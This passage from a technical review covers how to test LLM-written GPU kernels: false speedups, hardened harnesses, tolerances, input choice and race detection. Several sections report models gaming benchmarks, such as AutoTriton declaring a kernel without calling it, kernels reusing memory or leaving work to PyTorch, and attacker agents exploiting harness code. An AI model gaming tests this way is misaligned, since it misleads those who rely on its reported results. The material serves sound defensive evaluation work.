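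The other case looks more like an accident. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), published in January, describes the company's own error. Wafer's agent had written a kernel that multiplied matrices, applied dropout (which sets random entries to zero during training) and took the softmax of each row. It appeared to run 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch. However, it requested 65,792 bytes of shared memory per block, 256 more than the AMD chip it was written for has. That version of AMD's runtime software should have refused the launch but allowed it, and the kernel returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

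The garbage passed because the tolerance was far too wide for softmax. Softmax turns a row of 16,384 numbers into 16,384 positive shares that add up to 1, so the average share is about 0.00006. The test accepted differences of up to 0.001, about sixteen times the average share. A row of zeros would also have passed where the correct shares are close to the average.

Wafer's engineers became suspicious only because the kernel was so fast. The matrix product needs about 34 billion multiplications, and doing them in 0.020 milliseconds would require many times the chip's peak rate in 32-bit arithmetic. The engineers reran their existing defences by hand, and the kernel passed again. Those defences ran each kernel several times but compared only the timings and threw the outputs away. Wafer now compares the outputs bit by bit, which exposes this kernel because the contents of the memory it wrongly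 used change from run to run. A newer version of AMD's runtime rejects the launch.

### What hidden inputs change, and what the baseline changes

The Sakana and Wafer cases show that false speedups happen, but not how common they are. KernelBench-Verified comes closer to measuring that. Zhang and colleagues had each of seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write five kernels per task and kept the fastest correct one. They ran all measurements on only one type of GPU, NVIDIA's H200.

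They changed the test in two ways. First, each kernel had to be correct on four sets of inputs that the prompt had not explicitly shown the models: the standard values multiplied by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1. The input sizes stayed the same, because writing a kernel for a fixed size is a legitimate way to make it fast. Second, they let PyTorch use the chip's matrix units for 32-bit products, with inputs rounded to slightly lower precision, as most practitioners would. KernelBench had compared the kernels with PyTorch's slower default, so a submission that did little more than switch on the matrix units appeared much faster.

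Both changes contributed to the fall in GPT-5.5's mean speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, but the hidden inputs mattered mainly on single operations. There, they lowered the mean from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline lowered it further to 0.90. On short sequences of operations, most of which contain a large matrix product or convolution, the faster baseline lowered the mean from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85.

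The task counts show a similar pattern. The baseline change alone affected 53 of the 250 tasks, the hidden inputs alone affected 29, and both affected 6. A task counts as affected if the change made a large enough difference for at least one of the seven models, so these figures are not shares of kernels. Of the 29 tasks affected only by the hidden inputs, 26 are single operations, where a shortcut is easiest to find. One false result can noticeably distort an average. A speedup of 374 on one task in a hundred raises the geometric mean by about 6%, since 374^(1/100) ≈ 1.06.

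Only the hidden inputs test correctness, since a kernel that loses to a faster baseline can still compute the right function. A kernel that fails on hidden inputs is not always a hack. One normalisation kernel computed the variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, a well-known numerical programming mistake that loses accuracy. Its error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and 0.236 when they were three times as large.

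The 0.88 figure also depends on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the matrix units by default, GPT-5.5's mean speedup on short sequences was 1.63, but it solved only 84.5% of those tasks correctly, compared with 99% with 32-bit numbers.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the four input sets are fixed and now public, so a later model could anticipate them. An agent that learns which set its kernel failed on could also adjust the code to pass that set without fixing the fault.

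### A harness, step by step

The harness needs two separate processes. One holds the reference, the tolerance and the clock, and never loads generated code. The other, started afresh for each kernel, loads the code, receives the inputs and sends back the output. Liu and colleagues already use a new process for every evaluation, mainly so that a crash can't disturb the next one, but preventing tampering requires more. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, point out that KernelBench measures time with an ordinary Python function, which generated code in the same process can replace. Both the timing and the reference should therefore run in a process that the code can't modify. The reference needs this protection because speedup is measured relative to it, so slowing the reference raises the speedup just as well as making the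 kernel faster.

Before each launch, the harness fills the output buffer with a marker, a bit pattern that a correct result would not contain. The kernel has not written to any location that still holds the marker afterwards. Many kernels allocate their own output buffer, so the harness should also fill the free memory that the buffer will come from. Repeating the launch with a different marker catches kernels that use the old contents in their calculations, because their output changes with the marker.

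The harness draws the inputs after the kernel is final, from a random seed hidden from the generator. It uses new inputs for every launch, including the timed launches, so a result stored from an earlier launch will be wrong. It also has to check the outputs of the timed launches, or code could do the full work in the checked launches and less in the timed ones. An agent needs error messages to improve its code, so it can have a separate set of open tests that provide them. The hidden tests return only a pass or a fail and run as seldom as possible. The next section covers the choice of sizes, number types and values.

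The harness then runs the kernel several times on the same input and compares the outputs bit by bit, as Wafer does. If the contract lets the last digits vary between runs, the comparison needs a tolerance. A kernel that returns the same wrong answer every time will pass this check.

During these runs, the harness logs the kernels that the GPU executes and repeats one run with the kernel disabled, as KernelGenBench does. When timing a kernel, it waits for the whole device to finish, then compares the result with the hardware limit. A person inspects any kernel that comes near the limit.

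Finally, the harness itself needs to be tested. Running it on mutants, which are copies of correct code with one deliberate fault each, shows whether each part of the harness works. The table lists a possible set of mutants.

| Mutant | What should expose it |
|---|---|
| writes nothing, or only half of the output | marker values |
| adds whatever the output buffer held before | a second run with a different marker |
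| returns its first result on every later launch | new inputs for each launch |
| is correct only for positive numbers | hidden inputs |
| reads shared memory that it never filled | repeat runs |
| leaves the work to PyTorch and never launches its own kernel | log of launches |
| finishes its work after the clock has stopped | waiting for the whole device |

Someone has to think of each mutant first, and Zhong and colleagues give that job to language models. One agent tries to pass the test without doing the task, another changes the harness to block whatever worked, and a third checks that a legitimate solution still passes. On KernelBench, attacks modelled on published exploits succeeded in 62% of attempts against the original harness and in none against the finished one. The attacking agent in the loop was Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, but it could read the harness's source code.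 The finished harness also withstood attacks from two stronger models that could not read the code. Those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, had succeeded in 76% and 61% of attempts against the original.

These figures come from one task, though the other single-operation tasks use the same harness. They also cover only particular attackers, so a result of zero doesn't rule out remaining gaps. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the same method only reduced the success rate of published exploits from 50% to 39%.

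A harness can also wrongly reject correct kernels. To save effort on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the third agent with the reference solution. One of the changes then blocked a standard PyTorch function for compiling CUDA code, which legitimate kernels need. The check missed this because the reference solution never calls that function. The harness therefore needs, in addition to the mutants, a set of correct kernels written in different styles, all of which it must accept.

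### What filters and model judges miss

A simpler defence is to check the source code for forbidden or missing elements. AutoTriton, an earlier model for writing Triton code, received no reward in training when its code lacked the line that declares a Triton kernel. Liu and colleagues tested the released model and still found hacks in about 10% of its code for single operations. The model had learned to write the declaration without calling the kernel.

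Their own log of launches closes that gap but leaves a smaller one, because any kernel that runs will pass. One model wrote a kernel for a trivial sum and left everything else to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation. Such code is correct, but the test checks hardly any new kernel code. On short sequences of operations, 30.6% of AutoTriton's submissions were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

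Filters can also reject good code. A ban on library calls would exclude a kernel that sensibly uses cuBLAS for the matrix product and fuses the steps after it. *MusaCoder* (2026), a system for GPUs from the Chinese company Moore Threads, reports suspected cheating and reliance on library code separately from wrong results and crashes. A person can then at least review what the filter rejected and why.

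A language model that reads the code can find faults that no fixed rule describes. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judge the 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and beat the faster baseline. Both judges flagged six. Zhang and colleagues reviewed these, cleared two that had only fixed a size in advance, and counted the other four as hacks.

One of the four shows how reading the code can catch an error that tests miss. The task was to multiply each column of a square matrix of predictions by the corresponding entry in a row of targets, then average a function of the products. The kernel matched the targets to the rows instead. Averaged over a billion random entries, the two results are almost equal, and multiplying all the predictions by 3 or −1 doesn't change that. The kernel therefore passed every hidden test, but both judges spotted the wrong index immediately.

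Another of the four is doubtful. This kernel computes running products along a row and stops when the product reaches zero, leaving zeros in the remaining places. That is correct for finite inputs, because zero times any finite number is zero. The results differ only if an infinity or a NaN follows, as GPT-5.5's explanation correctly stated. Whether the kernel is faulty therefore depends on the contract's clause on special values, which the judges did not have. Claude's explanation, that the kernel fails for inputs of 1 or more, is wrong because the product of such inputs never reaches zero.

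The number of kernels the judges agree on is not a reliable count of wrong kernels either. Claude alone flagged eight more, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect algebraic simplifications whose results fell within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly for their treatment of NaN and other edge cases. Many of those 42 matter when checking whether the code is correct rather than whether it cheats.

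For robust-kbench, Lange and colleagues tuned three model judges, each on 30 kernels, half of them faulty. The judges were right about compilation in 82% of cases, about memory access in 80% and about numerical correctness in 73%. Using them as a filter before the real tests raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward computations. But 73% accuracy is poor for a final verdict. If 50 of 1,000 kernels are numerically wrong and the judge is equally accurate on correct and faulty kernels, it catches about 37 of the 50 but also rejects about 257 of the 950 correct ones. These judges ran on models from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

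The Stanford group recommends manually inspecting any kernel with a very high score, even if it passes every automatic check, because new exploits keep appearing as old ones are closed. That is practical for short benchmark kernels. But in a 7,000-line kernel, a reader might notice that the code never computes the softmax and would probably not notice a missing barrier.

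## Choosing test inputs and tolerances

A harness can establish that a kernel really computed the output it returned. How much a matching output proves about the kernel's correctness depends on the test inputs and on how large a difference the test allows for rounding.

### What the usual test leaves out

The usual test runs a kernel at one set of tensor sizes, with one number type, on a few random inputs. It compares the output o with the reference output r entry by entry and accepts the kernel if every entry satisfies

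|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol · |r|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, covers entries near zero, and the relative tolerance, rtol, allows more for larger entries. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01. It now uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones, as Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) note in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*

Testing a single size can hide mistakes in how a kernel handles data that doesn't fill a block. A Triton kernel for softmax, for example, loads a row into a block whose length is a power of two. A row of 3 numbers leaves one place in a 4-place block empty, and the kernel has to fill it with −∞, which adds nothing to the sum of exponentials. If the kernel fills it with 0 instead, it computes the softmax of a row with an extra 0, and every output is too small. A row of 256 numbers fills its block, so a test at that length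 can't reveal the mistake.

A kernel that passes tests on one number type may fail on another. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelMutate*, tested 838 CUDA kernels from public collections. Of the 548 that passed on five random 32-bit inputs, 362 failed only on 16-bit inputs. But 359 of those would not run at all on 16-bit inputs, which is not a fault if the kernel's contract covers only 32-bit numbers.

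Drawing more random inputs from the same distribution hardly helps, because row sums and maxima barely vary from one large random tensor to another. In the same study, Li and colleagues rejected 177 of the 838 kernels with five draws and 179 with 32. They rejected 289 when they spread 32 inputs over eight different distributions, and 309 with 32 inputs made of boundary values, such as zeros and extreme magnitudes. Some faults appear only when several values are related in a precise way, which almost never happens by chance. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) used a form of equivalence checking, which a later section covers, to find 600 faulty kernels among 6,988 that had passed differential testing.

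The comparison can also be too weak, as in the Wafer case. Agarwal and colleagues found that a tensor of zeros passes the 16-bit test on 4 of KernelBench's first 60 tasks. One of these tasks is again a softmax, over rows of 393,216 numbers, where the average correct entry is about 0.0000025, so small that zero falls within the tolerance. A model-written kernel for this task applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so its rows summed to 384 instead of 1. It still passed, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result.

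They now divide the overall size of the error (the square root of the sum of squares) by that of the correct output, and require a ratio below 0.02. This ratio doesn't depend on scale, but it can miss a local fault. If a kernel leaves one of 4,096 similar rows at zero, the ratio is only about 0.016 (1/64). Agarwal and colleagues' second measure, the largest single error divided by the largest correct entry, would catch this fault.

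### How large a rounding error can be

A tolerance should follow from the arithmetic the kernel performs. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause, barring overflow or underflow. An addition or multiplication therefore returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u.

Suppose a kernel adds up n products t₁, …, tₙ from left to right. The first product goes through one rounding when the kernel computes it and n − 1 more during the additions, so its contribution to the total is t₁ times n factors of the form 1 + δ. Later products pick up fewer factors. As long as nu < 1, a product of n such factors differs from 1 by at most nu/(1 − nu). The computed sum ŝ and the exact sum s therefore satisfy

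|ŝ − s| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|).

The table gives n·u for n = 4,096 and the smaller value √n·u, which is closer to the typical error. FP16 is the common 16-bit format, and BF16 is another with less precision but about the same range as 32-bit floating-point numbers.

| Format of the running total | u | Worst case, nu | Typical, √n·u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2⁻⁵³ | 2⁻⁴¹, about 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2⁻⁴⁷, about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
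| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 2⁻¹², about 0.00024 | 2⁻¹⁸, about 0.000004 |
| FP16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 2 | 2⁻⁵, about 0.03 |
| BF16 | 2⁻⁸ | 16 | 2⁻², or 0.25 |

For the two 16-bit formats, nu is at least 1, so the bound doesn't limit the error. Even in 32 bits, the bound is loose for long sums. With a million products, like those in the task on which the textbook kernel of Martínez and Sorensen failed, it allows an error of nearly 7% of the sum of magnitudes.

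The bound contains the sum of the products' magnitudes, which can be much larger than the magnitude of their sum. When large positive and negative products nearly cancel, the result is small but the rounding errors don't shrink with it, so a correct kernel can have a very large relative error that no fixed rtol can allow for.

Real errors are usually much smaller than the worst case because roundings go up about as often as they go down. Like the steps of a random walk, n independent errors of size u add up to roughly √n·u. This has been a rule of thumb for decades, according to *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021). A more exact version, which Shi (2026) uses in *Beyond atol and rtol*, treats the rounding errors as independent random numbers with mean zero. The probability that the error exceeds about λ√n·u times the sum of magnitudes is then at most about

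2n · exp(−λ²/2).

With n = 4,096 and λ = 6, this probability is about 0.01%, and the limit in 32-bit arithmetic is 0.000023, a tenth of the worst-case limit. *Probabilistic Error Analysis For Sequential Summation of Real Floating Point Numbers* (2021) reports probabilistic limits for plain left-to-right sums that are typically a hundred times tighter than worst-case limits.

Two further effects shrink the error. A GPU kernel usually adds in a tree, combining pairs, then pairs of pairs, so each product passes through about log₂ n = 12 additions instead of 4,095. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation Algorithms* (2021) gives error bounds that hold for any such order. Each rounding error is also proportional to the current partial sum, and partial sums stay small when the numbers have mixed signs. For numbers drawn from a distribution with mean zero, the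 √n·u rule therefore overestimates the error by about another factor of √n.

But rounding isn't random, and repetitive inputs can repeat the same error. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 ones in FP16, from left to right. The total stops growing at 2,048, just as a 32-bit total does at 2^24. The error is 50%, compared with 3% under the √n·u rule. Hardware can introduce a bias too. Shi measured Triton's matrix product on two NVIDIA GPUs and found that the sums were biased towards zero, as they would be if the chip truncated instead of rounding.

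In practice, a tolerance proportional to √n leaves a comfortable margin. Shah and Shrestha set the tolerance to √n times a small constant times the scale of the data. In their calibration run it was about 0.00003, roughly a hundred times the error of a correct kernel and less than a seventieth of the smallest error they wanted to catch.

### The reference rounds too

When a test compares a kernel with PyTorch in the same number type, the tolerance has to cover the errors of both. The error of a 64-bit reference is negligible, so nearly all of the difference comes from the kernel.

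Shi gives an example from Liger, a library of Triton kernels for training language models. For one entry of a BF16 gradient, the kernel returned 0.00146484, close to the 64-bit value of about 0.00146491. The reference, PyTorch in BF16, returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too large. PyTorch's default tolerances reject the kernel, although the error is in the reference. In the study, these tolerances rejected 24% of all runs of correct Liger kernels.

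Developers tend to respond to false alarms by widening the tolerance. Shi estimates from the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a system for serving language models, used 0.5 for both atol and rtol. It missed a wrong memory offset that corrupted the output, partly because the tolerance was too loose and partly because the test compared only a small portion of the result.

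Even a carefully chosen fixed tolerance has to fit very different inputs. For the gradient of RMS normalisation in BF16, correct kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs, but 0.125 on rows whose mean square is close to the constant e inside the square root. A test that uses 0.125 for every input is twenty times too lenient on the normally distributed ones.

Shi's tool, numoracle, instead computes a separate tolerance for every output entry. The tester writes the reference and notes the number format of each intermediate result. Numoracle then runs the reference in 64 bits and carries a limit on the rounding error through every step. If the kernel stores its output in 16 bits, a second check requires the stored number to be the rounded form of some value within the limit. This catches a kernel that cuts off digits instead of rounding, even though its error is less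 than the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers.

On 13 Triton operators from three libraries, numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels and harmless variants on each of two GPUs. It caught 116 of 124 mutants, while four common fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. Shi also tried tuning the fixed tolerances, using 400 configurations. Those with at most 1% false alarms on every group of Liger inputs caught at most 31 of 53 mutants, while numoracle caught 50.

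These results probably overstate the tool's ability to find faults somewhat, since about two thirds of the mutants change a rounding step, a number format or the position of e, the faults it is designed to find. Someone also has to write each reference with its formats. And the tool missed mutants that misplace e until the inputs included rows with a mean square near e. On ordinary rows, the resulting error is smaller than legitimate rounding, so a better tolerance can't reveal it. The same is true of the FlagGems routine that adds ε with the wrong sign.

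### A normalisation that skips one entry

A small planted bug shows how tolerance and inputs interact. Suppose an RMS normalisation of rows with 4,096 entries leaves the last entry of each row out of the sum of squares but still divides by 4,096. A loop limit or mask one too small would cause this.

In a row of standard normal numbers, the squares add up to about 4,096, and the last one typically contributes about 1. Leaving it out makes the root mean square too small, and every output too large, by a relative error of about

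1/(2 × 4,096) ≈ 0.00012.

Now let the last entry be 100 and all the others 1 or −1. The root mean square should be

√((4,095 + 10,000)/4,096) ≈ 1.855,

but the faulty kernel computes √(4,095/4,096), which is almost exactly 1. Every output is now too large by a factor of about 1.86, and any sensible tolerance exposes the bug.

On normal inputs, a test with a tolerance of 0.01 will almost never catch this bug. Setting both atol and rtol to 0.0001 allows an error of 0.0002 in an output of 1, so a typical row still passes. But a test with many rows will probably include one whose last entry is around 3, where the error is nine times as large, about 0.001, and the test fails. Whether the usual test finds the bug therefore depends on its tolerance and number of rows.

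The worst-case bound is too loose to catch this bug. For 4,096 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, it allows a relative error of 1/4,096 in the sum of squares, which is exactly the skipped entry's share. The probabilistic limit for λ = 6 is ten times smaller, so with a 64-bit reference it would expose the bug on ordinary 32-bit rows. If the kernel stores its output in FP16, the final rounding alone can change an entry by 0.0005, four times the effect of the bug. An ordinary tolerance on single entries would then miss the bug, so the tester needs the row with the large last entry.

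Such bugs may be uncommon in kernels that run only at the size they were written for. Li and colleagues included a test aimed at the last entry, and only two of the 565 kernels with a recorded result failed it. However, the test was inconclusive in about 30% of its runs, and they kept every task at its original tensor sizes, which often leave no remainder to mishandle.

### Two studies of weak tests

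In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) set out to show that the usual test accepts wrong kernels. The study uses 24 small programs, most written in Triton and a few written as CPU stand-ins. Fifteen are correct. In each of the other nine, Sarkar planted a kind of mistake that language models make. One omits the factor ½ from GELU, a function that neural networks apply to single numbers. Another has the softmax padding fault, and a third overwrites the running total of a matrix product instead of adding to it.

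The test method is fuzzing, in which a program generates many random inputs, here with random sizes too. A description of each operation lists its dimensions and the possible values for each, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. The expected output comes from a 64-bit reference, and each combination of operation and number type has its own absolute tolerance. With 30 runs per kernel and number type, the method rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added one more pair and repeated the test on five kinds of NVIDIA GPU, and the verdicts were the same on each.

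The softmax kernel failed in 13 of 30 runs, depending on the row length, which is good evidence for varying the sizes. The claim that the usual test accepts all nine faulty kernels is less convincing. Without the factor ½, GELU returns twice the correct value, and a tolerance of 0.01 should reject that on almost any input. When Li and colleagues replayed an adapted version of the collection, five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01 caught all ten faulty kernels without a false alarm. The study also can't show how often models make these faults because, as Sarkar acknowledges, they were planted.

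Shah and Shrestha measured a rate on kernels written by a model. The kernels came from the training data that Liu and colleagues released with *Dr. Kernel*, which contains 8,920 records, each ending in a Triton kernel. Shah and Shrestha selected 3,134 kernels for operations such as matrix products, normalisations and sums. The release doesn't record whether a kernel was correct, so they took a recorded speedup as the sign that the original harness had accepted it. They then removed kernels without suitable inputs and failures they attributed to the compiler or their own test setup, which left 2,638 kernels.

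Of these, 62.1% failed at least one of the ten checks. Most of the 39.5% (1,043 kernels) that the section on specifications described as wrong beyond any tolerance mishandle NaN or infinity. The rest gave different results on repeated runs, crashed, or returned the same piece of memory from every call, so that a second call overwrote the first result. One matrix product kernel had a recorded speedup of 4.04 because it reused memory in this way.

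Shah and Shrestha offer evidence against the objection that their checker is merely stricter than others and would reject any kernel it hadn't been designed around. Seven of their own kernels passed, but they had used six of them to set the tolerances, and the check on changed sizes applied to only one of the seven. They also injected errors of known size into correct operations and found that their thresholds separated right results from wrong ones, though the margin was thin in one check. Finally, they ran KernelBench's original code on 1,030 of the kernels, and it agreed with their copy of the standard test in 98.5% of cases. This shows that they represented the standard test fairly, but not that their own checks are right.

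The fourth piece of evidence, a manual review of 31 of the disputed kernels, is the most informative. Sixteen were judged to be broken outright and 8 to be wrong only under a tight tolerance, while the remaining 7 should not have counted. The sample was chosen to cover every type of failure, so these proportions don't apply to the whole collection, but they suggest that a fair number of the rejections are debatable.

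Shah and Shrestha also point out that the standard test accepts 1,487 kernels that theirs rejects, while theirs accepts only 14 that the standard test rejects. They argue that a merely stricter test would disagree in both directions. This seems wrong, because a stricter test accepts a subset of what a looser one accepts, so it would produce this one-sided pattern. A better answer to the objection that their test is merely stricter is that many of the failures have nothing to do with tolerance. However, most of these are the NaN cases, which count as faults only if the contract covers special values. The 8.7% that remain after excluding them also include kernels whose results vary between runs, which some contracts allow.

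Failure rates differ in other collections. Shah and Shrestha applied their checks to 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana's archive and, leaving aside failures with 16-bit numbers, rejected 43. Most of these could handle only one size, and only one returned wrong values on varied inputs. Li and colleagues found that 136 of the 548 kernels that had passed five random inputs failed on other 32-bit inputs, usually by returning wrong finite numbers. However, they assumed that a kernel must accept any finite input, which its publisher may never have promised.

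### A procedure for choosing inputs

The contract determines which sizes, number types and values the tester may use. Within those limits, the inputs should make each likely fault as visible as possible. The table gives examples for RMS normalisation.

| Input | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| rows of 1, 3, 7, 255, 257 and 5,000 entries | a remainder that the kernel skips or pads wrongly |
| entries of 1 and −1, with a single 100 in the first place, the last place or beside a tile boundary | an entry that the kernel skips or counts twice |
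| every entry 0.001, or every entry zero | a missing or misplaced e |
| every entry 300, in FP16 | squares that overflow because the kernel computes them in 16 bits |
| a NaN or an infinity in a known place | special values that disappear or move |

Input sizes come first because they are easy to vary. In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), Sarkar compared seven ways of generating inputs for the same planted faults, with eight runs per kernel. Row lengths of 128, 256 and 512 exposed faults in 64% of the runs of faulty kernels but never revealed either of the two softmax padding faults. Lengths of 1, 3 and 7 exposed faults in 78% of runs, including 100% for one softmax kernel and 62% for the other, and raised no false alarms.

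But small sizes alone aren't enough. One faulty attention kernel doesn't divide its scores by √D, where D is the length of the vectors it compares. With D = 1 the division makes no difference, and tests with only small sizes caught this fault in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for a mixture of small and large sizes. A reasonable set contains 1, a few small odd numbers, the tile size, the sizes one below and one above it, and at least one large size that is not a multiple of the tile size. When a dimension sets the number of terms in a sum, a large value also shows how the rounding error grows.

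The tester should repeat the runs with every number type in the contract and derive a new tolerance for each. The 64-bit reference must use the same input values as the kernel, after their conversion to 16 bits. Otherwise the comparison counts rounding error from the conversion as kernel error. If a kernel rejects a type, the harness should record a rejection rather than a wrong result.

Extreme values find the most faults but also cause the most false alarms. Sarkar's most aggressive inputs, which mixed zeros, very small and very large numbers, infinities and NaN, exposed faults in 99% of runs of faulty kernels. But the checker also rejected 94% of runs of correct kernels, because it treated every NaN in the output as an error, even when the reference returned NaN in the same place. The checker should require NaNs and infinities to appear in the same places as in the reference, require infinities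 to have the same sign, and apply the tolerance only to finite entries.

Numbers close to the largest a format can hold are still hard to test. A partial sum may overflow in one order of addition and not in another, so one correct kernel can return infinity where another returns a finite number. Li and colleagues' fullest test suite flagged 7 of Sarkar's 16 correct kernels, each time on inputs near this limit. Shi's tool returns "inconclusive" when its error limits reach the edge of the format's range, which seems right unless the contract specifies more.

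Finally, the tester can check algebraic properties that any correct output must have. Each row of a softmax sums to 1, and adding the same number to every entry of the input leaves the output unchanged. For RMS normalisation, reordering a row together with its weights should reorder the output in the same way, and doubling every entry of the row should leave the output unchanged, as long as e is negligible.

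Checking such a property can be more sensitive than comparing single entries. The mean-square check from the section on specifications should give 1, but the kernel that skips the last entry gives about 1.00024 on an ordinary row. FP16 rounding can hide this bug in any one output, but the rounding errors mostly cancel over 4,096 outputs, so a mean square computed in 64 bits should still reveal it. The comparison with a reference is still necessary, because a kernel that returns 1 for every entry also has a mean square of exactly 1.

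Testing this widely takes more GPU time than testing five random inputs, but not prohibitively more. Li and colleagues report that the five-input test took about 1.5 minutes of GPU time per kernel, while their full suite, with up to 32 planned runs using varied values and number types, took about 4.7 minutes.

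## Finding data races and memory errors

Comparing outputs can only reveal a fault that changed the output during the test. In a kernel with a data race, the result depends on which thread reaches a memory location first, and on a given GPU that may always be the same thread. A kernel that reads memory it never filled gives the right answer whenever the old contents are harmless, such as zeros. A kernel that writes past the end of its output damages data that the test doesn't inspect.

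Even a large test suite can miss such a fault. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel from FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels, in which pairs of threads exchange the largest score of each row through a shared buffer. After its main loop, the kernel reuses the buffer for other values, and no barrier stops a fast thread from overwriting a score its partner hasn't read yet. The kernel passed all 1,534 test cases. When the researchers inserted a delay before the partner's last read, 637 cases gave wrong outputs. After they added the missing barrier, all 1,534 passed even with the delay.

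### A missing barrier, step by step

The 300-line matrix multiplication from the LARK paper has the same kind of fault. Each block is a single warp of 32 threads and computes one tile of the product. The kernel cuts the two input matrices into 16 slabs, each 16 numbers deep, and loops over them. In each pass, the threads copy the slab from global to shared memory and wait at a barrier. They then read back the entries they need, many of which other threads copied, multiply them and add the products to running totals. The faulty version leaves out the second barrier that should follow, before the threads copy the next slab into the same place.

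PTX then permits the following order of events, where c is one cell of shared memory.

| Step | Thread 0 | Thread 1 | Cell c holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | copies a number from slab 1 into c | copies its own share of slab 1 | slab 1 |
| 2 | waits at the first barrier | waits at the first barrier | slab 1 |
| 3 | reads its entries of slab 1 | starts to read c, but the read is slow | slab 1 |
| 4 | jumps back and copies a number from slab 2 into c | is still waiting for the read | slab 2 |
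| 5 | continues | receives the number from slab 2 | slab 2 |

The matrix unit now combines a number from slab 2 with numbers from slab 1. Each affected output entry contains one wrong product among 256, so it still looks plausible.

A given GPU may never produce this order. All 32 threads start the read together, and the multiplication needs the values, so the chip has probably finished reading before any thread gets to the next copy. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the instruction the warp uses to read the slab makes its threads execute together but does not order their memory accesses. So another chip or compiler could expose the fault.

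### The condition on footprints

A phase is the part of a run between two successive barriers. Let W_p(t) be the set of memory locations that thread t writes in phase p, and R_p(t) the set that it reads. These sets are the thread's footprints. LARK requires, for every phase p and every two different threads s and t,

W_p(s) ∩ W_p(t) = ∅ and W_p(s) ∩ R_p(t) = ∅.

No thread may write to a location that another thread reads or writes in the same phase, though several threads may read the same location. The same condition applies to different warps and blocks.

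In the correct matrix multiplication, each thread writes to its own cells of shared memory before the first barrier, and the threads only read shared memory between the first barrier and the second. Without the second barrier, the reads of one slab and the writes of the next are in the same phase, and their footprints overlap at c. LARK rejects the kernel and reports two threads and the cell where their accesses conflict. It also rejected all six mutants in which Zhang and colleagues removed or moved a barrier.

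When a kernel has no data races, nothing that one thread does during a phase can change what another reads in that phase. A checker can therefore treat the threads as running one after another and still get the result that every possible timing would give. This is why proofs about a kernel's output usually begin by proving race freedom.

Memory safety also requires that every access be properly aligned and lie inside memory the kernel may use, and that every location be initialized before a thread reads it. Tools check for races and memory errors in three main ways.

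| Approach | What it needs | What it catches | What it wrongly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic tool (compute-sanitizer) | a GPU and inputs that trigger the fault | races in shared memory, bad addresses, uninitialised global memory and misused barriers, in the runs it observes | little, because it reports accesses that took place |
| Static verifier (GPUVerify and its successors) | the code and often a fixed launch size, but no GPU | races for all input values and timings that its model covers | races that the values in memory rule out, if the tool doesn't track those values |
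| Annotated proof (VerCors) | a contract and hints written into the code | races and out-of-bounds accesses for every launch the contract permits | correct code, when the hints are too weak or the solver fails |

### Watching a run

Compute-sanitizer comes with CUDA and observes a kernel's memory accesses as the kernel runs. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* manual describes its four tools. Memcheck reports out-of-bounds and misaligned accesses, initcheck reports reads of uninitialised global memory, and synccheck reports invalid uses of barriers and similar instructions. Racecheck reports conflicting accesses to shared memory with no synchronisation between them, so it can find a race even if the output of that run was correct.

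The tools catch a bad access only if the inputs make the kernel perform it, so the awkward sizes from the previous section are useful here too. PyTorch can also hide an access past the end of a tensor, because it reserves large blocks of GPU memory and places many tensors in each. A stray write may land in a neighbouring tensor, which memcheck won't report as an error. Switching off PyTorch's memory caching during the check avoids this.

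According to NVIDIA, racecheck covers only on-chip shared memory, so it can't detect two blocks writing to the same place in global memory. Initcheck covers global memory but not shared memory. NVIDIA continues to improve the sanitizer, and its *Release Notes* list fixes for possible false alarms in memcheck, support for more kinds of asynchronous copies and an option for detecting deadlocks. Still, the sanitizer found only 18 of 82 bugs in a comparison described in the section on equivalence with a reference.

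### From thousands of threads to two

GPUVerify, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft started in 2011, tries to prove without running a kernel that it has no races. Donaldson (2026), one of the tool's developers, describes the method in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. If barriers are the only means of synchronisation, a race-free kernel gives the same result whatever the timing. The tool can therefore examine a single fixed order of execution, as long as it reports any race it finds. This turns the parallel kernel into a sequential program, which would still contain the work of thousands of threads.

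The reduction to two threads makes that program small enough to analyse. A race is always a conflict between two threads, so GPUVerify keeps only two, with unknown numbers s and t, and tries to prove that they cannot conflict. Since s and t can stand for any two different threads, a proof covers every pair.

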